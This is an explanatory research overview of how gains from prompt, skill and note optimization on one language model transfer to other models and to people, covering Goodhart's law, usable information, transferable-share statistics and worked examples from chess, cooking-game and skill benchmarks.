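# How much of a text's gain carries over to other readers as it is optimized harder for one

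## What does it mean for a text's gain to carry over to other readers?

Text optimization improves a piece of writing by producing many versions, testing each on a reader, and keeping the ones that work best. The writing may be a prompt (instructions for a language model), a summary, a set of notes for an AI agent, or an answer to a question. The test reader is usually a language model, because having a model read thousands of drafts is much cheaper than having a person do it. But the finished text often goes to a different reader, such as a newer model, a model from another company, or a person. How well the text works for that reader depends on what the optimization changed.

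*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested six programs that optimize prompts. Each started with the sentence "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move" and rewrote it or added worked examples, trying its versions on one model at a time. The search used 559 puzzles, and the final test used another 559. The largest improvement was on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, an inexpensive Google model, which solved 26.3% of the test puzzles with the original sentence and 33.9% with the prompts from the optimizer SIMBA.

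The researchers then gave the best prompt found for each model, word for word, to the others. Flash Lite's prompt made five of the seven other models worse. The prompt tuned on Jev 1.13, a much weaker solver that started at 7.3%, improved all seven, by between 0.18 and 3.10 percentage points. Across all 49 pairings, the model receiving the prompt got better in 31, got worse in 16 and stayed the same in two.

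Suppose someone gives these prompts to a person learning chess. SIMBA's prompts for Flash Lite were about 930 characters long, roughly 22% chess advice and 78% examples. Advice to check forcing moves first could help a beginner. The examples, which give a board position as a string of letters and digits followed by the right move, would probably help much less.

A *reader* is whoever receives the text and acts on it or scores it, and a *judge* is a reader whose only output is a score or verdict. Flash Lite was the *training reader* for its own prompt because the search tried to raise only Flash Lite's result. A *held-out reader* plays no part in producing or choosing the text and serves only to test it. A ninth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, would not count as held out here because it proposed many of the rewrites, even though no search tried to raise its score. A reader's *gain* is its result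 with the optimized text minus its result with the starting text, and the *transferable share* is the held-out reader's gain as a fraction of the training reader's.

### Ways of applying pressure

*Optimization pressure* is how strongly the search has selected for texts that the training reader scores highly. The simplest way to apply it is *best-of-n*, in which a language model generates n candidate texts, the training reader scores them all, and the highest-scoring one is kept. Raising n increases the pressure without changing anything else about the procedure.

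Iterative rewriting builds each draft on the results of earlier ones. The optimizers in the chess study use those results in different ways. COPRO has a language model write several variants of the instruction, keeps the ones that score best, and refines them using only the scores. GEPA also gives the rewriter written comments on what went wrong, and it keeps a pool of prompts that each do best on some subset of the puzzles. SIMBA compares successful attempts with failed ones and derives rules from the differences. GEPA's comments can include the expected move, and when they do, the rewriter learns about chess as well as about the training reader.

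The most intensive method is to train the writer. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes texts, the training reader's response becomes the reward, and many small updates to the model's weights make high-reward texts more likely. *StudentSim* (2026) trains a chess tutor this way against a simulated student, then has human experts evaluate it as the held-out readers. Related methods train the writer on its own better drafts. *Decision-Sufficient State Representations* (Shen and Li, 2026) does this with an agent's running notes and tests the notes on a second model from another family.

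Candidates and training steps are different units, so researchers often plot both methods against a third quantity, the KL divergence. Write $\pi_{\text{init}}$ for the writer's starting distribution over texts and $\pi$ for the distribution after optimization. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(x)}\right].$$

The divergence is zero if the optimization has changed nothing, and it grows as the process produces texts that the original writer would rarely have produced. For best-of-n, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Ten candidates give 1.4 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), a thousand give 5.9, and 60,000 give only about 10. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the divergence grows roughly with the square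 of the number of steps. This is one reason why the usual training recipe, described in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

KL divergence is a good measure of optimization within one method but a poor way to compare methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and they advise against using it to compare the two. A writer can drift in ways unrelated to the score, and that drift still increases the divergence. Iterative rewriting is harder to measure this way because each draft depends on feedback about the last, so the number of candidates or rounds is a more practical measure.

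### Goodhart's law

The general worry about this selection is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he said that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For an optimized text, the measure is the training reader's result, and the goal is a text that works for readers in general.

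Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart is selection for noise. Suppose an editor tries fifty versions of a summary on one model and keeps the top scorer. That version is probably better than average, but it is also probably one that happened to suit this model, so other readers will like it less than the winning score suggests. Gao and colleagues work out the simplest case. Let the training reader's score be $\hat{X} = X + Z$, where $X$ is the quality that matters and $Z$ is independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. Then

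$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real, no matter how hard one selects. Well-behaved noise of this kind therefore reduces gains but never makes a text worse.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes texts out of the range where the measure worked. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. Among ordinary answers, the longer ones may be better, and a judge trained on those answers may learn that longer is always better. If selection on that judge's scores is strong enough, answers become so long that the extra text no longer improves them.

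*Causal* Goodhart can also involve length, but in this case padding doesn't improve an answer even at ordinary lengths. The information in an answer tends to make it both better and longer, so a writer who pads an uninformative answer only makes it longer.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. For example, a job applicant who learns that a model screens applications can fill a CV with phrases the model scores highly. The employer wanted the score to measure competence, but it now reflects whether the applicant studied the screener.

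El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing a measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. Researchers speak of *overoptimization* when the harm shows up in practice, with the score being optimized still rising while a more trusted one falls.

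### What a reader can use

Goodhart's law explains how a measure can fail, but it doesn't define the part of a text that any competent reader could benefit from. Ordinary information theory is not much help either, because it counts information that only an observer with unlimited computing power could extract. By that standard, an encrypted message contains as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, even though everyone else would find it unreadable.

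Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, deal with this by tying information to a class of readers. Call the class $\mathcal{V}$. Each member $f$ is a way of turning a text $x$ into probabilities for the answer $y$ to some task. The class's remaining uncertainty, once it has the text, is the lowest average loss that any member achieves:

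$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right].$$

The same quantity without the text is $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing)$, and the *V-information* is the drop from one to the other:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

If readers can only guess the answer to a yes-or-no question, their uncertainty is 1 bit. Suppose a note lets them give the right answer a probability of 0.9 every time. Their loss falls to $-\log_2 0.9$, about 0.15 bits, so the note holds about 0.85 bits of usable information for them. The same note in a language they can't read holds no usable information for them.

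Rewriting can therefore create usable information without adding any facts, just as decryption does, although Shannon's mutual information cannot increase this way. So a gain from clearer wording is as real as a gain from new content, provided the readers in question find the wording clearer.

V-information can't be negative, because its definition requires that members of the class be able to ignore the text. A particular model with fixed weights may be unable to ignore it, which is how Flash Lite's prompt could lower the results of five other models.

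A text can help human readers more than models, or the reverse. *Language and Experience* (2025) reports that models learning to play games did better with advice written by a model than with advice written by people. The human advice contained analogies ("orange is like terminator") and tips on how to approach a game, which human learners readily used but which were harder for the model to interpret.

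Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, measured a gap in the other direction. They drew on more than six million product listings from the online marketplace Etsy and had GPT-5-mini decide from a listing whether to select the product or pass over it. Then they measured how much the text helped a second model predict that decision. Listings from before ChatGPT's release held 0.645 bits of usable information, and later ones held 0.143 bits more, out of a possible increase of 0.355. The change for human readers, measured by predicting human choices, was −0.015 bits, with a 95% interval from −0.044 to 0.014. The machine gain stayed positive when the researchers used other models, so it isn't specific to one. But it only shows that the text became a better predictor of the machine's decision, and a buyer relying on that machine may be no better informed about the product.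 The data are observational, so ChatGPT's release need not be the cause.

### Three sources of gain

An optimized text can therefore raise the training reader's result in three ways. It can contain more *usable information*, such as advice to look at forcing moves, which would help most chess players, human or not. It can contain a *shared quirk*, a feature that raises the results of several models without informing a human reader. Or it can contain a *private quirk*, which helps only the training reader, such as an odd phrase that happens to lead one model to the right approach.

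Quirks that models share are hard to catch by checking with a second model, because it will tend to have the same ones. *More Reader Data or a Better Teacher* (2026), a study of which sentences people highlight on web pages, provides evidence that models lean the same way. The best single frontier model scored 0.060 lower in average precision (a ranking score from 0 to 1) than a small model trained on readers' own highlights, and combining seven frontier models still left a gap of 0.042. If each model's errors were its own, combining seven should have cancelled out much of the error, but it closed less than a third of the gap. Some of the small model's lead may come from familiarity with one platform's users, but the result is a reason not to treat agreement among models as a substitute for agreement with people.

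A transfer test doesn't reliably show which of the three sources a gain came from. A gain for every reader is evidence of information, and a gain for only the training reader is evidence of a private quirk, but some readers don't benefit from real information. For example, a line that fixes formatting mistakes is useful to a model that makes them, but it doesn't help Jev, which picks its move from a list of legal ones and can't get the format wrong. A strong reader may also fail to gain from good advice because it already plays that way.

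The hypothesis under test is that early gains come mostly from usable information, and later gains come increasingly from shared and private quirks. The reasoning is that a bare starting text leaves out information that would help any reader, and adding it produces large improvements that a search should find quickly. Once that information is in the text, the differences between the remaining candidates depend increasingly on how one particular reader reacts to wording. If this is right, the *marginal share* (the transferable share for the latest stretch of optimization alone) should fall first, and the share counted from the start should follow more slowly.

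The share need not fall as the search continues. With the normally distributed noise described above, the expected share would stay constant from the first candidate to the last. The share could also rise, if a search found a quirk early and the useful advice only later. The chess results are compatible with any of these patterns, because the transfer test compares only the starting sentence with finished prompts. Flash Lite's prompt may have stopped suiting the other models in the first round of rewriting or in the last.

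## How is the transferable share measured, and when does the number mislead?

To find out which of these patterns a search follows, researchers need to test both readers at several points along the way. Let $G_A(t)$ be the training reader's gain after $t$ rounds of optimization, and $G_B(t)$ the held-out reader's gain with the same text. The transferable share is

$$s(t) = \frac{G_B(t)}{G_A(t)},$$

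and the marginal share is

$$m(t) = \frac{\Delta G_B}{\Delta G_A} = \frac{G_B(t)-G_B(t-1)}{G_A(t)-G_A(t-1)}.$$

Suppose a prompt search has four checkpoints, with these gains in percentage points:

| Checkpoint | Training reader's gain | Held-out reader's gain | Share | Marginal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 16 | 11 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 22 | 11 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

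The transferable share falls from the second checkpoint on, but the held-out reader keeps improving until the third. Going back to the first checkpoint's text when the share first falls would lose a third of the held-out reader's best gain.

This happens because each new share is a weighted average of the old share and the marginal share:

$$s(t) = \frac{G_A(t-1)\,s(t-1) + \Delta G_A\,m(t)}{G_A(t-1)+\Delta G_A}.$$

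While the training reader is still improving, the transferable share falls whenever the marginal share $m(t)$ is below it. The held-out reader's gain changes by $m(t)\,\Delta G_A$, so it rises while the marginal share is positive and peaks when the marginal share reaches zero. When the marginal share is positive but below the transferable share, the transferable share falls even though the text is improving for both readers.

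A falling share is therefore not by itself a reason to stop optimizing. It is mainly useful for judging how far to discount the training reader's score. The marginal share, like the exploitation rate (a marginal measure from work on AI judges), is a better guide to when to stop. But it is noisier, because it divides one small difference by another, and locating a peak can take many test tasks.

### A worked case: notes for a cooking game

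Shen and Li's study of an agent's running notes gives enough data to work out one such share. The agent plays a text game in which it explores a house, reads a recipe, and must find, cut and cook three ingredients. One wrong cut or cooking method loses the game. At every step, a writer model rewrites the notes, which can hold at most 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words). A reader model then chooses the next action using only the notes and what is currently in view. The reader used in training is a version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, that Shen and Li taught to play and then froze.

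In training, the writer proposed several versions of the notes at a given step and carried each one forward through the following steps, rewriting it as it would in a real game. A version scored well if the reader, using these later notes, gave high probability to the correct actions at up to 12 later decisions. The writer learned first from the best versions and then from pairs of best and worst. Carrying the notes forward was essential to the score, which had a correlation of 0.48 with how the game ended, compared with at most 0.07 without this step.

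The training reader won 3.3% of 90 test games with the untrained writer's notes and 10.4% with the trained writer's notes, a gain of 7.0 points (95% interval 1.9 to 12.2). The held-out reader, a version of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, went from 2.2% to 5.6%, a gain of 3.3 points. Dividing the held-out reader's gain by the training reader's gives a transferable share of 0.47, so about half of the gain seems to carry over.

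Shen and Li's appendix makes this figure look much weaker. The held-out reader's wins rose only from two games to five. The training reader's 10.4% is an average over three training runs that differed only in their random seeds. These runs won 3, 14 and 11 games, against 3 for the untrained writer. The held-out reader saw notes from only the first run, which gained nothing on the training reader, so the transferable share for that writer is undefined.

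Changing the hardware moved the denominator from zero games to six. On a second graphics processor, the same trained writer won 13 games with the training reader, and the untrained writer won 7.

Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, recommends Fieller's method for putting an interval around a ratio. It keeps every value $\rho$ for which $G_B - \rho\,G_A$ is statistically indistinguishable from zero:

$$|G_B - \rho\,G_A| \le 1.96\sqrt{\sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_{AB} + \rho^2\sigma_A^2}.$$

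Here $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the standard errors of the two gains, and $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance. The published interval implies a standard error of about 2.6 points for the training reader, and the win counts imply about 2.9 for the held-out reader. If the two gains are independent, the interval for the share runs from about −0.4 to 2.4, so the trained notes could have hurt the held-out reader or helped it more than twice as much as the training reader.

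This interval is still too narrow because it accounts for variation between games but not between training runs. The three runs gained 0, 12.2 and 8.9 points on the training reader, so their average has a standard error of about 3.6 and is less than two standard errors above zero. When the share's denominator might be zero, Fieller's method gives an unbounded interval. Franz points out that switching methods doesn't fix this, since the stated confidence level of any method that always gives a finite interval can be badly wrong. The cooking games are weak evidence that a second model can use the trained notes, and they put almost no limit on the share.

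### Small gains, ceilings and unequal readers

Many searches improve the training reader only slightly, so the share often has a small denominator. Shen and Li planned to test the share in a harder version of the game, where the agent wanders for 20 or 40 steps after reading the recipe. They wrote down in advance that the second reader should keep at least half of the gain. The training reader gained 1.5 points, with an interval that included zero, and the second reader gained nothing. They recorded the test as failed but vacuous, because there was no clear gain to keep. In the chess study, the best prompt that Lesort and colleagues found for GPT-5.6 Luna was the original sentence, so there was no gain from which to calculate a share.

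Averaging the shares from many small experiments doesn't solve this problem. If both gains are pure noise around zero, their ratio follows a Cauchy distribution, and the mean of a thousand such ratios is no more informative than a single ratio. It is better to average the gains first and divide once, and to report both gains next to the share.

A reader that already does well has little left to gain. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) defines this remaining room, or *headroom*, as the best score any wording could produce minus the score with the starting text. Nobody can observe headroom directly, because finding a better prompt gives only a lower bound on it.

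Agent skills are documents of instructions that an AI agent reads before a task. In *SkillCenter* (2026), giving a model the one skill a task required made a decisive difference only if the model lacked the knowledge in that skill. A held-out reader that already had the knowledge would have a transferable share of about zero.

Ceilings can also distort the share. If the held-out reader reaches its ceiling first, its gain stops growing while the training reader's continues, so the share falls even if every addition to the text is real information. If the training reader reaches its ceiling first, the share rises.

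Readers also differ in how well they can use good information. In the cooking games, the training reader won 95.6% of the test games when it could see the full history, and the second reader won 77.8%. Shen and Li also tried a hand-written rule that was not optimized for either reader. It told the untrained writer to keep the locations of food, tools and appliances, which doors and containers were open, and how the rooms connected. The rule raised the training reader's win rate by 11.1 points and the second reader's by 8.9, a ratio of 0.80. So even a text tuned to neither reader may not reach a ratio of 1, and the trained writer's 0.47 looks a little better compared with 0.80 than with 1. Both ratios, however, are based on only a handful of games.

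### Why score retention is a different quantity

Some studies divide scores instead of gains. *SkillAdam* (2026) presents a program that repeatedly revises an agent skill, keeping a record of which earlier fixes worked. The researchers optimized skills on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and gave them unchanged to the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. They reported *retention*, the smaller model's score divided by the larger model's, which averaged 81.3% over six benchmarks.

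Retention can be high when the text adds nothing. Let $b_A$ and $b_B$ be the two models' scores without any skill. Then

$$\text{retention} = \frac{b_B+G_B}{b_A+G_A} = w\,\frac{b_B}{b_A} + (1-w)\,s, \qquad w = \frac{b_A}{b_A+G_A}.$$

Retention is thus a weighted average of the share and the ratio that the models would have with no skill at all. The smaller the gain is compared with the original score, the less the share matters. The scores in the paper give these values:

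| Benchmark | Retention with no skill | Retention with SkillAdam's skill | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA (trivia with search results) | 98% | 90% | 0.31 |
| DocVQA (questions about document images) | 91% | 99% | 1.47 |
| SpreadsheetBench (editing spreadsheets) | 86% | 80% | 0.74 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 87% | 92% | 1.62 |
| LiveMathematicianBench (theorems) | 39% | 49% | 0.61 |
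| OfficeQA (US Treasury records) | 67% | 77% | 0.86 |

Retention can overstate how much of the gain transfers. On SearchQA it was 90%, but the skill raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by only 3.0 points, compared with 9.8 for GPT-5.5, and the two models' scores were closer together without the skill. The theorem benchmark has the lowest retention, but GPT-5.4-mini got twice as large a share of the gain there as on SearchQA.

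Retention is more misleading for SkillOpt, a rival optimizer in the same paper. SkillOpt's ALFWorld skill has a retention of 76.1%, although GPT-5.4-mini succeeded less often with the skill (66.4%) than without it (73.1%).

These shares are rough because the no-skill scores come largely from an earlier paper and each test case ran only once. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.5 gained only 6.0 points, so small errors change that share a lot. The gains also use the no-skill score as their baseline, so they include the effect of a first draft that existed before the search began.

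### Answers in the wrong format

An optimized text often changes the form of a model's answers as well as their content. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) tested three optimizers on questions that require facts from several articles. The prompt required the output to be a JSON object (a standard format for structured data) and nothing else. Reasoning appeared before the object in 2.7% of outputs with the original prompt, compared with 25.7% with the prompts optimized by TextGrad, 38.9% with GEPA and 62.2% with MIPROv2.

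The optimized prompts scored higher because the scoring program looked for the object anywhere in the output. A strict program would have rejected every answer that began with reasoning. If a strict program scores the held-out reader's answers, or a tight length limit cuts them off, good advice can appear harmful.

A low share can also mislead. Giummarra and colleagues used GEPA to tune a separate prompt for each of two models on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. DeepSeek V4 Flash went from 85.2% to 90.8%, mainly because it more often gave a complete answer in a form the scoring program could read. Qwen3.8-27B went from 82.8% to 90.4% because more of its answers were correct. A low share for DeepSeek's prompt might therefore mean only that the other model already formats its answers properly.

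One remedy is to score every answer with both a strict program and a tolerant one. Another is to read the answers that changed. Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, examined the scoring messages for every task that passed under one condition and failed under another, and found real mistakes, such as filling in missing data by the wrong method.

Longer answers can also distort the share. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, points out that added instructions can change both what an agent knows and how much computation it uses. A prompt to reason aloud might help a model that would otherwise answer at once but do nothing for one that always reasons first. Measuring the share fairly therefore requires giving both readers the same tasks, starting text and output limits.

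### Overfitting to tasks

A text can also fit the particular tasks used in the search too closely. *TextReg* (2026) describes prompts that improve on the training tasks while the gap between those tasks and other kinds widens, often as the prompts fill up with narrow instructions. This *task overfitting* lowers the gain on new tasks even for the training reader, so it is distinct from *reader overfitting*, which lowers the gain for new readers even on the same tasks.

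Giummarra and colleagues saw a gain disappear even though the reader stayed the same. SkillOpt proposed 20 edits to a skill for Qwen and accepted one, which raised the score on the questions used for selection from 0.620 to 0.776. On 500 new questions, Qwen scored 3.2 points lower with the edited skill than with the simple starting prompt.

The cooking games show an even larger drop. Shen and Li chose their trained writer because the training reader won 12 of 45 validation games with its notes, compared with 1 with the untrained writer's notes. On the test games, the two writers tied for that reader. Dividing the second reader's test gain of 3.3 points by the training reader's validation gain of 24.4 would give a share of 0.14. That would look like severe reader overfitting, even though the training reader's own gain had disappeared on the test games.

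Some of this loss is just selection noise. If an optimizer tests $k$ candidates on $n$ tasks and none of them is truly better than the starting text, the winner will still appear better by roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_\Delta}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2\ln k},$$

where $\sigma_\Delta$ is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between a candidate's score and the starting text's score. In one of Giummarra and colleagues' runs, with 20 candidates and 50 mathematics problems, this comes to 8.3 points. The search reported a gain of 6.0 points, and 0.4 remained on new problems.

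The formula implies that the measured share can fall as the search gets longer, even when the true share is constant. Suppose that every candidate in a search like this one truly helps both readers by 10 points, so the correct share is always 1. If we measured the training reader's gain on the search tasks, it would look like about 18 points after 20 candidates and 21 after 200. The apparent share would fall from 0.55 to 0.48, even though the text has no quirks. The formula is only approximate, since it treats candidates as independent, but the inflation does grow with the length of the search.

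Both readers therefore need testing on tasks that the search never used. The difference between the training reader's gains on the search tasks and on new tasks measures task overfitting. The share should describe the difference between the two readers' gains on new tasks. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) separates its tasks in this way, but for only one reader. After a search on 24 tasks, the researchers tested the prompt on 500 others that shared no topics with them. The score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the 24 tasks. The researchers attribute the gap to choosing among prompts with few tasks and a noisy judge.

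### Checking what the share consists of

To separate a text's content from its quirks, one can paraphrase it, keeping the advice but changing the wording, and test both readers again. If the training reader loses its gain and the held-out reader keeps its own, the original wording probably contained a quirk that only the training reader responded to. If both lose their gains, they may have responded to the same quirk, or the paraphrase may have dropped something useful.

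A sound test needs several paraphrases of the optimized text and several of the starting text, so that the effect of rewording cancels out. That effect can be large. *PROOF* (2026) reworded factual questions for 18 models without changing the facts or the answer options. One neutral rewording, a request to be concise, lowered one model's accuracy by 26.5 points and raised another's by 14.8.

The paraphrases also have to preserve the content. *The Wording Effect* (2026) varies the wording, names, tone and sentence order of test problems and checks that the correct answer stays the same. For whole documents, *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) lists the content of a skill and writes every version from that list. The researchers caution that length, emphasis and order can still differ between versions. Paraphrasing can also miss some quirks.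 For example, if an irrelevant example happens to help one model, a faithful paraphrase would keep it.

Another control is a sham text, which matches the optimized text in length and style but has no useful content. Huang compared data-science skills with instructions for setting up office supplies, matched in length to within 1%. Across 56 tasks and nine model configurations, the pass rate was 67.5% with the real skills, 66.9% with the office-supply instructions and 68.3% with no skill. The real skills scored 0.6 points higher than the sham (interval −2.2 to 3.4), so their content had no measurable benefit.

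Choosing a sham takes some care because irrelevant text can still contain useful information. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026) tested reference passages against shuffled, masked and irrelevant versions, and some of the irrelevant passages contained correct answers by coincidence.

Another weakness of an ordinary sham here is that nobody has optimized it. Months of search might find a meaningless text that one model responds to very well. *Evaluating Compressed Memory* (2026) addresses this problem in a related setting, where a small trained network turns an earlier passage into numerical input for a frozen language model. The researchers trained a second network the same way but gave it a constant input with no information about the passage.

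Removing the constant input raised the model's prediction error by 1.24 nats, so the model had come to depend on it. But the constant did not clearly improve on a third network that received only the most recent text, which the model already had access to. The error was 0.31 nats lower with the real passage than with the constant. A test that only removed the optimized input would have greatly overstated the value of its content.

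The equivalent for a written prompt would be to run the same search for the same number of rounds on text about an unrelated subject. Any gain from that text would come from its length, style or quirks. Subtracting that gain from each reader's gain would give a better estimate of what the content contributes.

Finally, the held-out reader's gain can be compared with what a text written for that reader achieves. Let $x_A$ be the text optimized for the training reader and $x_B$ a text that the same procedure produces for the held-out reader. The scaled share is

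$$s^* = \frac{G_B(x_A)}{G_B(x_B)}.$$

Both gains now belong to the same reader, so differences in ability and headroom largely cancel out.

Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026), in *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*, provide data on four small models from which the scaled share can be calculated. For each model, they collected problems on which thinking before answering changed whether the answer was right. GPT-5.4 then turned the lessons from those problems into a few sentences of advice. When predicting which error a program will raise, models gained 6.0 points with their own advice and 4.4 with another model's, a scaled share of 0.73. For writing code, the gains were 3.6 and 2.7 points, a scaled share of 0.75. For working out a program's input, a model's own advice raised its score by 3.5 points, while another model's advice lowered it by 0.7.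 Across all the tests, the gains were 3.5 and 1.3 points, a scaled share of 0.37.

The scaled share's denominator can still be close to zero. When predicting a program's output, the models gained only 0.8 points from their own advice and lost 0.7 with borrowed advice, so the scaled share was about −0.9. The scaled share also requires a second search, for the held-out reader, with the same budget. If that search were weak, the borrowed text would look better than it is.

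## Must the share fall as optimization increases?

The share need not fall as a search continues, leaving aside selection noise and ceilings. If the noise is normally distributed, the share stays the same from the first candidate to the last, so a falling share must have another cause.

### A model in which the share never changes

Call the training reader A and the held-out reader B, and suppose their scores for a candidate text are

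$$S_A = I + Q_A, \qquad S_B = I + Q_B.$$

Here $I$ is information that both readers can use, and $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are the private quirks of readers A and B. We assume the three parts are independent and normally distributed across texts, each with mean zero. The starting text is an average candidate, so both gains start from zero.

Let $M_n$ be the average value of the highest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 for ten draws, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. A's expected gain under best-of-n is

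$$G_A = M_n\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(I)+\mathrm{Var}(Q_A)}.$$

The selection ignores B's quirks, so they average zero in the chosen text. B gains only the information, and its share is

$$\frac{G_B}{G_A} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(I)}{\mathrm{Var}(I)+\mathrm{Var}(Q_A)}.$$

The number of candidates doesn't appear in this ratio. If both variances are 1, the gains are:

| Candidates | A's gain | B's gain | Share |
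|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.50 |

These numbers follow from the assumptions and are not measurements. B gains half a point for every point that A gains, so the marginal share is also one half throughout. The gap between the readers still widens from 1.09 to 2.29 points, which could easily be mistaken for growing overfitting.

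The share stays constant because extreme information and extreme quirks become rare in the same way. A text with a very high score usually has quite a lot of both, because a text that is extraordinary in only one is even rarer.

Some real optimization resembles this model. A reward model is a judge trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) concludes that optimizing against reward models is much like choosing among independent normal draws. The paper also bounds the possible gain by the amount of preference data.

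### Forecasting the share before the search

The model doesn't need separate, independent parts. If the two readers' scores are jointly normal, the best prediction of B's score from A's is a straight line, and the slope of that line is the share:

$$s = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S_A, S_B)}{\mathrm{Var}(S_A)}.$$

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) uses this relation to analyse best-of-n, with a reward model as A and the answer's true quality as B.

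The slope gives a forecast that takes little effort. Before optimizing anything, one can generate 200 ordinary candidates, score them with both readers and fit the line. In the example above, the estimated slope would be near 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.06.

Noise in A's scores makes the fitted line too flat. To correct for this, one can score A on two separate sets of tasks and B on the second set only. Dividing the covariance between A's first score and B's score by the covariance between A's two scores then gives an estimate of the share on new tasks.

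The forecast applies only to readers like B. Suppose A and B are language models that share a quirk with no effect on people. If the information, the shared quirk and A's private quirk each have a variance of 1, the slope is 2/3 for B and 1/3 for a person. A forecast based on B would then be twice the gain people get.

In the normal model, the scaled share equals the correlation between the readers' scores. This correlation depends only on how often the readers agree about which of two texts is better. For example, readers who agree on two-thirds of pairs have a correlation of 0.5.

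Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested a forecast of this kind in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on data with different proportions of labels flipped. Each model in turn served as the true standard and the other nine as training readers, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the training reader's accuracy on a fixed test set with a measure equivalent to the scaled share after optimization.

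Reward model accuracy correlated with the outcome at 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.64 under reinforcement learning. Accuracy was therefore somewhat predictive, but reward models with similar accuracy could still have very different outcomes, which the normal model doesn't allow.

The same check would be misleading if made only on the best texts from a search. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove that with normal distributions, the correlation between measure and goal among top-scoring candidates shrinks to zero even while the goal keeps improving. In the example with equal variances, the correlation between the two readers' scores is 0.50 over all candidates and 0.18 among A's top 1%. The top texts differ so little in A's score that B's quirks account for most of the variation in B's score. The slope of B's score on A's is 0.5 in both groups, so it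 is the better statistic.

The slope formula also covers information and quirks that vary together. If their covariance is $c$, and B's own quirks are independent of both, the share is

$$s = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(I)+c}{\mathrm{Var}(I)+\mathrm{Var}(Q_A)+2c}.$$

Majka and El-Mhamdi prove this for the case where the information varies more than the quirk. A length limit could make $c$ negative, because a sentence that works only on A takes up space that useful advice could have filled. With $\mathrm{Var}(I)=1$, $\mathrm{Var}(Q_A)=4$ and $c=-1.5$, the share is −0.25. B then loses at a constant rate from the first round of selection. That rate can change only if one of the normal model's assumptions fails.

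### When the information runs out

The normal model has no upper limit on useful information, but real tasks do. For example, only a limited amount of chess advice can both fit in a prompt and help a given player. Once the text contains that advice, further gains have to come from something other than useful information.

Suppose that after $k$ steps of optimization, the text's information is worth $10(1-e^{-k/2})$ points to each reader, and appealing to A's quirks adds another $k$ points for A alone.

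| Step | A's gain | B's gain | Share | Marginal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 8.6 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 19.9 | 9.9 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

The hypothesis predicts this pattern, in which the marginal share falls well before the share does. But B's gain never falls. It levels off at 10 points while A's keeps growing. Stopping at step 4 because the share had dropped would leave B's gain 1.4 points lower than it could have been, and continuing to step 20 would waste computation without harming B.

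Pure selection can produce the same plateau. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse a goal that is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, plus an independent, exponentially distributed error. If the error averages 0.1, the average goal value among the selected candidates rises from 0.5 to about 0.9 once the search keeps only the top tenth, and stays there however strict the selection becomes.

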